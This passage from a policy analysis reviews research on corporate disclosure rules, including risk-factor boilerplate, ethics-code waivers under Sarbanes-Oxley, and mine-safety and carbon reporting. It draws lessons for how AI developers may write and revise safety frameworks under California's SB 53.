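The researcher must choose the number of topics. Dyer and colleagues tried between 10 and 400 and found that the model's fit improved little beyond 150. They also gave research assistants groups of six words, five of them from one topic, and asked which word didn't belong. The assistants' choices matched the software's groupings more often with 150 topics than with 200 or 250.

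Three of the 150 topics grew far more than the rest:

| Topic | Increase in median words, 1996–97 to 2012–13 | Main rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair value and impairment (what assets are worth now, and losses in their value) | 4,317 | An accounting standard on measuring fair value |
| Internal controls | 2,216 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act |
| Risk factors | 2,093 | The SEC's 2005 rule |
| Customer accounts, the next largest | 590 | None identified |

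Each of the top three topics jumped in length when its rule took effect, and no other topic shrank enough to offset the increase. Dyer and colleagues conclude that the three account for virtually all of the growth in annual reports. The table doesn't show this directly, because the three increases add up to about 8,600 words while the median report grew by about 26,000. Medians for separate topics need not add up to the median for the whole report, since a topic that fills many pages in a minority of reports can have a median near zero. But the three topics grew the most, and they were also unusually repetitive, generic and short of specifics.

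Companies wrote more on these topics even when the rules had little relevance to their business, often using boilerplate. They did this less with fair value, where they seem to have felt freer to omit immaterial information.

Generic text can still contain information. In their blog post on an earlier version of the study, the researchers report that only the risk factors seemed to give the market new information. Longer risk disclosures were associated with more trading and larger price movements around the filing date, and they helped predict how strongly a company's shares would later move with the market. The disclosures on fair value and internal controls showed neither relationship.

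Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure"*, says that such a high-level study gives a useful overview but cautions against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding. Dyer and colleagues take no position on whether the trends are bad. They did not directly measure how useful the text was, and they note that professional investors may respond to long or repetitive reports differently from amateurs.

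### Why companies keep writing it

Congress and the SEC have told companies to make their risk warnings specific and concise. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) found that judges and SEC staff tend to be easier on companies that ignore this advice. The details and effect sizes below come from the 2018 working paper of the same title.

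The study covered more than 500 court opinions from 1996 to 2015 in which companies had asked a judge to dismiss a suit over forward-looking statements. In over 80 percent of them, the judge ruled on whether the company's warnings were adequate for the safe harbor. When judges found warnings inadequate, their most common reason was that the company had left out a material risk. Some judges treated length as a sign of quality. One noted approvingly that Motorola's risk factors extended "beyond eight pages". Another judge accepted a company's warnings because they were "virtually identical" to wording the Ninth Circuit had approved.

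The statistical test used 144 lawsuits from 2006 to 2015. The researchers compared each company's risk section with that of the company whose business was most similar. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in length lowered the probability that a judge would find the warnings inadequate by 7.6 percent, and the same move in vagueness lowered it by 13.7 percent. (These are marginal effects, so they are best read as percentage points.) The benefit of vagueness came mainly from leaving out names rather than figures. The effect of length weakened after the researchers adjusted for the subjects that the warnings covered, which suggests that long sections did better partly because they mentioned more risks.

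The study also examined 33,725 company-years of filings, of which 1,607 drew an SEC comment letter about risk factors. Vagueness and length made little difference to whether a company received a letter, but companies that used more of the three-word phrases common in their industry received fewer. The effect was small. Filings at the 75th percentile for use of these phrases were about half a percentage point less likely to draw a letter than those at the 25th, compared with an overall rate of just under 5 percent. Using phrases common across the whole economy was not associated with fewer letters. Vague wording and industry-standard wording were only weakly correlated (0.22).

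In a random sample of 200 letters from SEC staff to companies, the most frequent complaint was lack of specificity. But the staff asked the company to add a risk factor in 57 of the letters and to remove a risk factor in only 7. A company that wants to avoid trouble with the SEC therefore has much more reason to add a warning than to delete one.

In the published version, Cazier and colleagues also found that after a judge accepted a company's warnings, others in its industry borrowed the language more often. Court rulings on warnings also led these companies to lengthen their own warnings. Accounting firms make borrowing easier. A director at one of the four largest told the researchers that his firm keeps a database of risk factors and SEC comments to help clients draft their reports.

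Companies copy each other's disclosures even when a risk is new and they have no old text to reuse. Choi, Gulati, Liu and Pritchard studied what 3,000 companies wrote about Covid-19 between 2020 and 2023 and, according to the law firm Allen Matkins, found "follow the leader" copying of the first disclosures. The first AI developers to publish frameworks under SB 53 may similarly have set the wording that later developers will use.

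According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026), companies and industry groups told the SEC that risk sections had grown much longer because they curb opportunistic lawsuits, not because shareholders find them useful. These companies and groups were asking for new safe harbors, so they had an interest in blaming lawsuits, but their account fits the court data.

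However, the court data cover only companies that investors had already sued, and only cases in which a judge ruled on the warnings. If a company warns plainly that its main product is failing tests, and its share price falls gradually instead of collapsing later, investors may never sue, and the legal benefit of its candor won't appear in the data. The researchers also acknowledge that warnings with more boilerplate might be better in some way they did not measure. Their results concern warnings attached to forecasts. When a risk has already materialized, vague wording can itself lead to a lawsuit, as it did for Facebook.

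### What vagueness costs

Specific warnings are more useful to investors. Hope, Hu and Lu found that when risk factors contained more named entities, share prices reacted more strongly and analysts were better able to assess the company's risk. *Risk Factor Disclosures* (Filzen, McBrayer and Shannon, 2023) found that companies that made quarterly updates to their risk factors had lower returns afterwards than companies that did not, so the market had not fully absorbed the news when the updates came out. Most of this delay came from important but less specific updates, and analysts underreacted to them too.

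These studies show that vagueness harms investors, but it is less clear that it harms the company. If investors react strongly to a specific warning, the share price may fall, and an executive with bad news may prefer that they absorb it slowly. Other research cited in the 2018 working paper links longer risk sections to a higher cost of capital, which should give companies a reason to shorten them. But the lawyers who draft these sections have more reason to worry about lawsuits than about the company's borrowing costs.

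### The SEC's 2020 reform

The SEC's 2020 rule on summaries for risk sections over 15 pages was part of a wider reform that also aimed to make those sections less generic. The agency told companies to disclose "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones and to group them under headings. It discouraged generic risks and required companies that included them to put them at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors".

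*SEC Risk Factor Disclosure Rules*, by Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi, compares the reports of 439 S&P 500 companies before and after the change. The average risk section grew from about 12 pages to about 13, and 79 percent of the companies wrote more. The summaries account for only part of the increase, since the average was over 12.5 pages without them. The average reached almost 13.5 pages in the second year, according to Cooley PubCo (2023), a law firm's blog, and leveled off in the third, according to *Risk Factor Length Still Not Decreasing but Holding Stable* (2023).

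These years also included a pandemic, a war in Europe and high inflation, and about 150 of the companies added a separate climate risk in the second year alone. Risk sections might have grown even more without the reform, but the studies have no comparison group to test this. Swift and Colon (2024), in *A Content Analysis of the Modernization of Regulation S-K*, also found longer risk sections after the reform, but they studied only 75 very large companies and had no comparison group.

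The 15-page threshold had some effect. Thirty-two companies in Kingsley and colleagues' sample cut their risk sections from more than 15 pages to 15 or fewer, and only one of them included a summary. Swift and Colon read filings by hand and found many whose risk sections stopped just short of 15 pages. But a page limit does not make the remaining text more specific. Most companies that had to write a summary listed all or most of their risk headings, often word for word, instead of choosing the most important.

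Companies also followed the other requirements without achieving their purpose. More than 70 companies put at least 20 risks under a single heading, which does little to help readers find a particular risk. A third kept generic risks, which the SEC had discouraged, and listed them under the "General Risk Factors" heading.

The reform also let companies update their account of how the business had developed instead of repeating it, and link to their discussion of lawsuits instead of reprinting it. Swift and Colon found that business sections still became longer and that repetition in the legal sections did not change significantly. On average, 77 percent of a company's legal section matched the text from its other years.

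### Which rules produce specific text

Some disclosure rules reduce boilerplate. Lang and Stice-Lawrence studied more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries outside the United States from 1998 to 2011, a period in which many countries made international accounting standards mandatory. They compared companies that had to switch to these standards with companies that did not. The switch made annual reports longer, but it lowered the share of boilerplate and made reports easier to compare with those of similar companies.

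The added text concerned matters such as financial instruments, pay and accounting policies. This probably explains much of the difference from risk factors, although the researchers did not test this. A company describing its financial instruments has to write about the ones it owns, but it can describe what could go wrong in terms that would suit almost any company. Some countries may also have enforced the new standards more strictly than the old ones, which would have had a similar effect.

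Companies that improved their reports the most also gained the most in analyst coverage, institutional ownership and ease of trading, while those whose boilerplate increased gained little or nothing. The study covers only reports in English, so it provides less evidence about companies that write mainly for local investors.

The table sets the features of disclosure rules that seem to affect wording beside the corresponding parts of SB 53.

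| Feature of the rule | Effect on the text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Open question, such as "what are your risks?" | More generic | The framework describes the developer's "approach" to ten topics |
| Question that only the company's own facts can answer | More specific | Partly, in the transparency report on each new model |
| Liability for leaving out a risk, with no penalty for padding | Longer and more generic | Weaker pressure, because the topics are fixed and the public can't sue |
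| Liability for breaking a precise commitment | Probably more generic | Strong pressure, because breaking the framework is a violation |
| Officials who compare filings within an industry | More like competitors' text, but more specific if the officials ask questions | No assigned reviewer |
| Page threshold that triggers extra work | Shorter near the threshold, but no more specific | None |
| Permission to leave out immaterial matters | Possibly less filler | None for the ten topics |

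The transparency report is a better place than the framework to demand specifics. A developer that names its outside evaluator in the framework risks a violation if it later hires another one without updating the text. The report can name the evaluator that tested a model already released, and nothing the developer does afterwards can make that statement false. California could require the report to give each evaluator's name, the dates of the tests, and the results that would have stopped the release. A developer could not copy those answers from a competitor or from its own report on the previous model.

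## What companies did when they had to report changes to their own policies

An AI safety framework mostly sets out what the developer will do, whereas risk warnings describe dangers, so the framework's closest securities precedent is section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which concerns companies' codes of ethics. Under both section 406 and SB 53, the company writes the policy, publishes it, and must report changes to it. The SEC's rules under section 406 date from 2003, so researchers have had time to check what companies did.

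### Section 406 and Item 5.05

Congress wrote section 406 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had used outside partnerships to keep debts off its books. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, held stakes in some of these partnerships, so he profited from deals with his own employer. According to FindLaw's *Corporate Ethics and Sarbanes-Oxley*, Enron's directors had waived parts of the company's code of ethics to allow this, and the press reported the details only afterwards.

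Under the SEC's rules, a public company must state in its annual report whether it has a code of ethics for its chief executive, chief financial officer and chief accounting officer. A company without a code must explain why. *From Loyalty to Conflict* (Rodrigues, 2009) cites research by Joshua Newberg, who found no company that chose to explain.

Once a company has a code, Item 5.05 of Form 8-K requires it to report, within four business days, any substantive amendment to the parts that cover these executives. It must also report any waiver, with the executive's name and the date. It doesn't have to give reasons for either. It may post the information on its website instead of filing it if it has said in its annual report that it would.

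The SEC defined a waiver as the company's approval of a "material departure" from the code. A company also grants an implicit waiver if an executive officer learns of a material departure and the company doesn't act within a reasonable time. A board therefore can't avoid disclosure by ignoring the departure.

Suppose a chief financial officer wants to lease a building to the company, and the code forbids such deals. The board can refuse, grant a waiver and disclose it, or amend the code first. If it amends the code, its Item 5.05 report will describe the new wording but not the executive or the lease. A company that wants to avoid publicity can instead adopt a permissive code at the start, so that it has nothing to report. Rodrigues cites a 2004 handbook for lawyers which advised that the fewer waivers a company needs to grant, the better, but warned against drafting a code solely to avoid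 waivers.

### One waiver among 200 companies

In *Placebo Ethics*, Rodrigues and Stegemoller searched five years of disclosures by 200 randomly chosen public companies and found one waiver reported under section 406.

The low number of waivers might have meant that executives were obeying their codes. Rodrigues and Stegemoller could test this because another SEC rule, Item 404, requires companies to describe their larger transactions with executives, directors, major shareholders and their families. Companies must describe these transactions whether or not their code of ethics permits them, and usually do so once a year in the proxy statement.

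The two rules overlap when a company does business with one of its top executives. If the proxy statement shows such a deal and the code prohibited it, the company should have disclosed a waiver at the time. Rodrigues and Stegemoller found 33 instances in which companies appeared to have broken section 406 by not disclosing one. In another 70 instances, the company had nothing to waive because its diluted code did not forbid the kind of self-dealing that had brought down Enron.

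Some codes were probably hard to classify. An earlier draft, quoted in Truth on the Market's *Disclosure of Ethics Waivers Under SOX* (2010), reported 30 apparent violations and 74 diluted codes, even though the draft covered one year less. The cross-check also misses any deal that a company left out of its proxy statement, so it may understate violations.

Rodrigues and Stegemoller then collected every waiver that public companies had filed with the SEC in the six years after the act, and found only 36. Share prices generally did not react to them, which Rodrigues and Stegemoller took as a sign that companies use waivers to disclose only harmless matters. Compliance Week's *Ethics Waivers Rare, Most Posted on Corporate Web Sites* also reports that waivers were rare, but adds that companies generally announced them on their websites instead of filing them with the SEC, so the count of 36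 is incomplete.

Rodrigues's earlier article gives a closer look at the filings. She counted the Forms 8-K about codes of ethics from the first half of 2007:

| Type of disclosure | January to March 2007 | April to June 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Amended codes | 19 | 37 |
| New codes | 22 | 20 |
| Waivers | 2 | 2 |

In those six months, companies reported 98 new or amended codes and four waivers. Three of the waivers let executives sell or donate shares, or arrange to sell them, at times when the code barred trading. The fourth came from PriceSmart, a chain of warehouse clubs, whose managers had sometimes flown on a private plane partly owned by the company's officers and shareholders. PriceSmart had also bought a share in a jet from a company its managers owned, at a price it described as better than a competitor's.

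Rodrigues acknowledges that section 406 may have stopped boards from granting waivers they would once have granted freely. The cross-check can't rule this out, because it finds only deals that went ahead. But it does show that a lack of deals doesn't fully explain why there were so few waivers.

### Approvals that were not waivers

Langevoort (2010), in *Placebo Statutes?*, agrees that section 406 has produced little of value, but he is less inclined to blame the SEC and companies' lawyers. Congress tied disclosure to whatever a company had written in its code, and did so in a text Langevoort calls frightfully ambiguous. It could instead have banned executives from doing business with their companies, as it banned most company loans to executives, or required companies to disclose such deals immediately. Congress also gave the SEC only six months to complete these rules and many far more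 important ones.

The most damaging ambiguity was in the word "waiver". Many codes allow a conflict of interest if the executive reports it to directors who have no stake in the deal and those directors decide the deal is fair to the company. When they approve a deal, it is unclear whether they have permitted a departure from the code, which would be a waiver, or followed it.

In December 2002, a committee of the American Bar Association asked the SEC to clarify that an approval is not a waiver. The SEC's final rule did not address the point. Langevoort suspects that securities lawyers, who learn from one another at conferences and on committees, soon adopted the association's interpretation. He knew of no prominent case in which the SEC had challenged it. At least one company wrote into its code that an approval is not a waiver.

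Mori (2006), in *A Proposal to Revise the SEC Instructions for Reporting Waivers*, calls this interpretation "hypertechnical" and proposes that companies disclose every approval promptly. Langevoort thinks it was legitimate for lawyers to rely on the ambiguity, since Congress could have written "approval" instead of "waiver". Oddly, though, Enron itself might not have had to report the decision that led to the law under this interpretation, because its code explicitly let senior management or the board approve conflicts like Fastow's.

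Langevoort also disagrees with Rodrigues and Stegemoller about what a good code should contain. They suggest it should prohibit executives from doing business with the company. He thinks it need only prohibit deals that are unfair or hidden from the board. By that standard, some of the 70 diluted codes may have been sensible. But even with a sensible approval process, investors had to wait for the next proxy statement to learn about a deal. Langevoort concedes that a broader definition of "waiver" is probably closer to what the drafters wanted.

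### Whether the law caused the dilution

Rodrigues and Stegemoller write that companies evaded the law by "watering down" their codes, which implies that the codes were once stricter. A writer at Truth on the Market had predicted in an earlier article that companies would weaken their codes to avoid disclosing waivers, and he welcomes the study as support. But he admits that its results don't show that the codes were once stricter, because they may have been just as weak before 2002. Newberg, who studied how codes changed in response to section 406, called the effect relatively modest.

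*Strategic Compliance* (Min 2023) provides better evidence on how companies choose between strict and permissive wording, because it compares two policies within the same companies. It covers the policies that S&P 500 companies had posted online about insider trading and about related-party transactions, which are deals with their own executives, directors and major shareholders. About 76 percent of the insider trading policies banned employees from using confidential information to trade in other companies' shares, a broader ban than federal law clearly imposes. But 81 percent of the related-party policies exempted whole categories of deals, such as donations to charities that the company's executives run, and executives don't have to tell the company about exempt deals.

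Among companies that had published both policies, 88 percent were strict about insider trading and lenient about related-party transactions, so differences between companies can't explain the pattern. Min argues that companies write strict rules where the authorities are likely to detect violations and punish them heavily, and lenient ones where enforcement is weak. She calls this "strategic compliance".

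Min's sample includes only companies that chose to post their policies, and she could not trace when they had done so. Enforcement may also not be the whole explanation, because strict policies can expose different people to liability. In *SEC v. Panuwat*, an employee of the drug company Medivation learned that Pfizer was about to buy it and bet that the shares of Incyte, a similar company, would rise, which they did by about 8 percent. In 2022 a federal judge let the SEC's case against him proceed, partly because Medivation's policy prohibited trading in other companies' shares. Medivation's strict wording exposed its employee to liability rather than the company, whereas a developer that writes a strict AI safety framework under SB 53 exposes itself.

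Venzuela (2016), in *Study validates effectiveness of Sarbanes Oxley 406 Financial Code of Ethics*, describes research with a more favorable result, which found fewer corrections to published earnings where senior financial officers had adopted a code of ethics. The journal version, *Sarbanes–Oxley Section 406 Code of Ethics for Senior Financial Officers* (2018), tracked companies' adoption of these codes from 2005 and checked in 2011 that they were still in place. Companies that already took accounting seriously may have been more likely to adopt a code, so the code may not have caused the difference. The result also concerns having a code, not having to report changes to it.

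The public could at least read the codes, but the codes came to look alike. *The Cut and Paste Society* (2012) examined the codes of 75 American companies in five industries and found that their content and language had converged in ways regulators did not want.

### Amendments

Companies have reported far more amendments than waivers. *A thematic analysis of code of ethics disclosures in SEC 8‐K* (Cullinan, Holowczak and colleagues, 2024) examined all 2,121 filings under Item 5.05 from 2004 to 2020, about 125 a year. It used latent Dirichlet allocation, which Dyer and colleagues used on annual reports, and found four topics in the text. Only one was waivers. The others were updates and clarifications, substantive changes to the code, and reorganizations in which a company merged several codes or split one up.

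Companies filed fewer Item 5.05 reports in later years, and routine updates and clarifications became the most common type. These were shorter and easier to read than the more important reports, which disclosed waivers or substantive changes.

Cullinan and colleagues found significant reactions to the filings in trading volume and volatility, but not in price. They suggest that investors disagreed about what the disclosures meant. If some investors buy on the news and others sell, trading can increase without moving the price in a consistent direction. The filings therefore seem somewhat more useful than Rodrigues and Stegemoller's price tests suggested, although neither result shows that investors punished companies for weakening their codes.

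### Whether readers notice a revision

Investors often fail to notice changes even in a company's most important filings. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) compared every American company's annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with its reports for the same period a year earlier.

They measured similarity in four ways, including cosine similarity. The software counts how often each word appears in each document, multiplies each word's two counts together, and adds up the results. It then divides the total by two numbers, one for each document, which are the square roots of the sums of the squared counts. Documents with the same words in the same proportions score 1, and documents with no words in common score 0. Another measure, Jaccard similarity, works like Nelson and Pritchard's copying score but compares single words instead of three-word sequences.

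The table applies both measures to an invented commitment, "We will test every model."

| Revised sentence | Cosine similarity | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "We will test every major model." | 5 ÷ (√5 × √6) = 0.91 | 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83 |
| "Each model will undergo our tests." | 2 ÷ (√5 × √6) = 0.37 | 2 ÷ 9 = 0.22 |

Adding "major" frees the developer from testing its smaller models but barely changes the sentence. The other revision looks like a thorough rewrite, though it keeps the commitment. These measures help find changes across thousands of filings, but a person still has to judge whether a change matters.

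Cohen and colleagues sorted companies into five groups each month by how much their latest report had changed. They then calculated the return from buying shares in the group that had changed least and short selling the group that had changed most, which means selling borrowed shares to profit if the price falls. After adjustment for standard risk factors, this strategy earned 0.34 to 0.58 percent a month, or up to 7 percent a year. When they looked only at changes to the "risk factors" section of the reports, it earned 1.88 percent a month, or more than 22 percent a year. That is the highest return they highlight, so the lower range is a better guide to the typical effect.

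The strategy worked because most revisions contained bad news. The researchers classified 86 percent of the changes as negative in tone, and companies that made large changes later had lower profits and went bankrupt more often. Their share prices did not move unusually when the reports came out, but fell over the following months as the bad news reached investors in other ways.

Their main example is Baxter, the medical products company whose warnings had troubled Judge Easterbrook. In its annual report for 2008, Baxter warned of possible "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pump. In the next report, published on February 23, 2010, the company warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments" and mentioned recalls 50 percent more often. The share price barely reacted. In late April *The New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening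 the rules on such pumps, and in early May it reported that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. Around the time of these articles, the shares fell more than 20 percent in two weeks.

Cohen and colleagues tested whether inattention was the cause by using SEC records of who had downloaded which filings. When more investors downloaded a company's new annual report together with the previous one, the share price reacted more strongly at once and moved less afterwards. Investors also found changes easier to understand when the company pointed them out with phrases such as "compared to last year". This evidence is observational, and companies may choose to point out the changes that are easiest to understand. Still, it gives good reason to think that a list of changes would help readers, even when they could compare the two texts themselves.

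Researchers who track a few AI developers are less likely to miss a revision than the investors in these studies, who had thousands of companies to follow. But the researchers can find a revision only if somebody has kept the old text, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to leave it online.

### The reasons companies give

SB 53 requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to justify the change, but section 406 doesn't require a company to justify amending its code. British corporate governance is a better precedent for evidence on justifications. Under a system known as "comply or explain", listed companies in Britain must either follow the recommendations of a national code, such as having different people as chair and chief executive, or publish their reasons for not doing so.

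Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 British companies outside the financial sector from 1998 to 2004 in *Corporate governance in the UK: Is the comply or explain approach working?* (2010). Compliance with Britain's corporate governance code increased over the period, but companies that departed from it often gave standard explanations that contained little information for shareholders, and some gave no explanation. A 2009 study for the European Commission, led by the consultancy RiskMetrics, found that companies across the European Union did not sufficiently explain more than 60 percent of their departures from national codes.

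In a separate paper, Arcot and Bruno found that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the British code outperformed the others, including those that complied fully. A rule that forced every company to comply would have prevented some sensible departures. But shareholders have to tell from the explanations which companies had genuine reasons and which copied a stock phrase, and they appear to have put little pressure on companies to explain themselves better.

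The increase in compliance suggests that having to explain a departure makes companies somewhat more likely to accept the default, even if nobody examines the explanation closely. Newberg found no company that preferred explaining to adopting a code of ethics, which also supports this. In both cases, though, complying was often easy. The British code mostly concerned the composition and procedures of the board, and an American company could satisfy section 406 with a code copied from someone else.

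### Predictions for framework changes under SB 53

SB 53 gives developers a stronger reason to write permissive policies than section 406 gave companies. A company that broke its own code could grant a waiver, disclose it and stay within the rules. SB 53 has no waivers, so a developer that departs from its framework breaks the law even if it announces the departure. To comply, it has to change the framework first or write one that already allows what it may want to do.

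The law requires developers to justify only changes to their frameworks, so a developer that starts with vague commitments never has to explain them. Much of the dilution will therefore probably happen in the first framework that a developer publishes under the law. This prediction is easier to test than the corresponding claim about codes of ethics, because several developers published voluntary frameworks before 2026. Researchers can compare those with the frameworks that took effect under SB 53 and with later revisions.

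Developers are also likely to build approvals into their frameworks. A framework might require outside testing before every release "unless the chief safety officer determines that existing evidence is sufficient". If the officer made that determination, a release without outside testing would comply with the framework, and the developer would have no modification to publish. Such a clause may be sensible, since a minor model update may not need another full round of tests. But readers would not know whether the officer had used it once or for every release. California could adapt Mori's proposal and require developers to disclose each use.

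The meaning of "material modification" may depend on who interprets it first. If officials say nothing, law firms will advise clients on what counts. Judging by the history of "waiver", a narrow interpretation could then become standard before anyone challenges it in court. California's attorney general could prevent this with early guidance. If New York's AI office defined the term first, developers that operate in both states might follow its definition everywhere.

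If developers instead publish a notice for every change as a precaution, most notices will probably concern clarifications and reorganizations, as they do under Item 5.05. Readers could easily miss an important deletion among them. *Lazy Prices* supports the European Union's changelog requirement with its findings. An effective changelog would quote the old and new wording of each commitment, because a developer could truthfully describe adding the word "major" as a clarification.

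The British experience suggests that many justifications will be generic, such as that the developer updated its framework to reflect experience and evolving best practice. The duty may still discourage some changes, particularly small ones that aren't worth the attention, but it is less likely to stop a developer from changing a commitment it finds burdensome.

Min's results suggest that frameworks will be strict on some subjects and lenient on others, depending on what outsiders can detect. A developer can hide how it uses an unreleased model in-house more easily than it can hide a failure to publish a report with a new model, so it has less reason to write strict rules about in-house use. It may still commit firmly to protecting its model weights, since their theft would hurt it whether or not the state enforced the framework.

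Researchers will be able to repeat part of Rodrigues and Stegemoller's cross-check by comparing developers' frameworks with their transparency reports. If a developer promises in its framework to have outsiders test every model before release, and the transparency report on a new model shows that no outsider took part, the developer has apparently broken its framework. Without that promise, the framework would have allowed the release. Only officials can make the same comparison for safety incidents and internal use, because the developers' reports on these are confidential.

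Rodrigues and Stegemoller recommended abolishing the disclosure of waivers and instead requiring companies to report every deal with a top executive immediately, whatever their codes allowed. A company can't avoid that duty by rewriting its code. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to disclose which tests they ran, who ran them and which safeguards were in place at release, whether or not their frameworks mention them. SB 53 already does this partly, since a developer must publish transparency reports even if it commits to very little in its framework.

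## Before-and-after studies of mine-safety and emissions reporting

Some disclosure rules already require companies to report what they do rather than what their policies allow. American mine owners must report safety violations, and large industrial sites must report greenhouse gas emissions, whether or not they have promised to reduce either. Economists have studied whether such rules have real effects, meaning changes in what firms do.

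### How the studies separate a rule from other causes

Injuries may fall after a disclosure law takes effect for reasons unrelated to the law, such as companies buying safer machines or a recession closing the worst sites. Researchers therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in firms that a rule covers with the change in similar firms that it doesn't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a rule took effect, injuries per 1,000 workers fell from 40 to 30 at the mines it covered and from 36 to 30 at other mines. Researchers assume that the rate at the covered mines would also have fallen by 6 without the rule, so they credit the rule with the remaining drop of 4.

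The two groups can start at different levels, but the comparison is valid only if they would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Nobody can observe that, so researchers can only check whether the groups followed the same trend in earlier years and whether anything else affected one group more than the other.

### Mine safety in financial reports

In July 2010, three months after the explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law with a short section on mine safety. The section, which LegalFix reproduces as *§ 78m–2. Reporting requirements regarding coal or other mine safety*, requires public companies to report figures for each mine in their annual and quarterly reports, including serious safety violations, orders over imminent danger, and the dollar value of proposed penalties. Companies must include citations that the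 authorities later reduced or withdrew, according to an article on Mondaq. They must also file a Form 8-K when inspectors issue an imminent danger order.

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects mines, already published this information on its website, so investors could already look up everything the law required companies to disclose. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) used this to measure the effect of putting public facts into a financial report. It compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners don't. Both groups faced the same inspectors and safety law.

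The study covered 151 SEC-registered owners. Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 percent at their mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13 percent, as Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, reports. Dividing by inspection hours matters because inspectors who stay longer find more violations. Labor productivity fell by 0.9 percent relative to mines without the reporting duty, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*

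Christensen and colleagues think the SEC filings worked because investors read them, whereas many investors may not have known about MSHA's website or understood its data. When a company disclosed an imminent danger order on Form 8-K, the median share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse than when the order appeared only on the website, and mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much. Socially responsible funds reacted especially strongly.

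The effect on share prices is hard to estimate precisely. An early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, estimated the average fall after such a filing at 0.39 percent. Even a fall of that size would cost the shareholders of a $5 billion company almost $20 million, far more than SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

The Upper Big Branch disaster itself might explain part of the improvement. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that in the second year after a disaster, other mines in the same state had accident rates 18 to 80 percent lower and productivity 11 percent lower. Christensen and colleagues also found that work became safer and slower. Their comparison removes any effect the disaster had on all mines equally, but it would not remove a stronger reaction among listed owners, who had just watched investors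 sue Massey. Funds and share prices reacted to the filings, which makes disclosure the more likely explanation but doesn't rule out the disaster.

Companies could also have reported fewer injuries without preventing any, as a Massey miner described. But citations, which government inspectors write, fell too. The loss of productivity is another sign that mines changed how they worked, since hiding an injury doesn't slow production.

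### Carbon reporting in Britain

Since 2013, Britain has required its listed companies to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. As with the mines, much of the information was already public. The European Union's emissions trading system kept a register of emissions from each large factory, but anyone who wanted a company's total had to trace the owner of every site and add up the figures.

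Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, did that tracing for 24 British companies and about 100 listed companies in 11 other European countries, from 2009 to 2018. In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

ln(emissions) = a + b × Post + c × (Post × Treated) + controls

"Post" is 1 once the rule is in force and 0 before, and "Treated" is 1 for British companies. The coefficient *c* is therefore the extra change at British companies. The controls include each company's usual level of emissions, its size, national economic growth and trends in its industry. Because the equation uses logarithms, an estimate of −0.082 for *c* means a fall of about 8 percent. The main estimates were falls of about 7 to 9 percent.

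Emissions also fell by about 10 percent relative to sales, so the companies had not just produced less. The researchers found no significant change in profit margins. Companies with many sites, several lines of business and a large share of their emissions abroad improved less.

The register strengthens this study because outside verifiers check its figures and the method of measurement did not change when the British rule began. A company therefore could not have produced the fall by changing how it calculated emissions for its annual report. Downar and colleagues also excluded factories that had closed. They left out power stations because Britain introduced an extra carbon charge on them in the same year.

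The researchers suggest that the annual report acted as a "pillory" by showing customers, employees and investors a single embarrassing emissions total, which gave managers a reason to reduce it. More than two-thirds of the British companies had already given some information to a voluntary project that had no binding standards. The researchers think the mandate may have completed an unraveling that had stopped partway.

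The size of the effect depends on the method. In a 2020 draft of the study, Downar and colleagues put it at 14 to 18 percent and also found a 9 percent rise in production costs that the published version does not find. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) estimated a fall of about 16 percent, but used companies' voluntary reports and outside estimates instead of the register. Another version of the paper attributes the fall to pressure from large investors, other stakeholders and competitors. All the covered companies are British, so anything else that affected British companies differently after 2013 could have influenced these results. The same regulations introduced other environmental reporting duties.

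Some of the emissions may have moved elsewhere. A company that shuts down its own generator and buys electricity lowers its direct emissions, even if the power plant that supplies it burns just as much fuel. The British rule covers a company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys, but not its other suppliers' emissions. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* (2024) found that British companies' reported emissions fell after the rule, while the estimated emissions from goods and services they bought rose. Companies seem to have lowered their reported emissions partly by shifting pollution to their suppliers.

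### Carbon reporting by American facilities

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has made large industrial facilities measure their greenhouse gases since 2010. More than 6,200 facilities reported that year, and they produced roughly half of the country's emissions. Unlike the mine and British rules, this program produced mostly new information. The first figures stayed private until the EPA published them in January 2012.

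*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compared these facilities with similar ones in Canada, which had published their emissions since 2004. After the EPA released the data, emissions from the American facilities fell 7.9 percent relative to those from the Canadian ones. The American facilities' owners invested more in equipment, and Tomar found no sign that they had cut production or moved it abroad. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang) found a 7 percent fall in the emission rates of power plants that the program covers.

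Tomar attributes the cuts to managers comparing their facilities with their competitors'. The program publishes details down to individual boilers and furnaces, so a manager could see where a similar plant did better. The spread of emissions within industries fell by 20 to 31 percent. How dirty a facility was relative to its peers predicted how much it later cut when Tomar used figures that were public at the time, but not when Tomar used more recent figures that managers could not yet see. Facilities whose owners often looked up competitors' financial filings also reduced emissions more.

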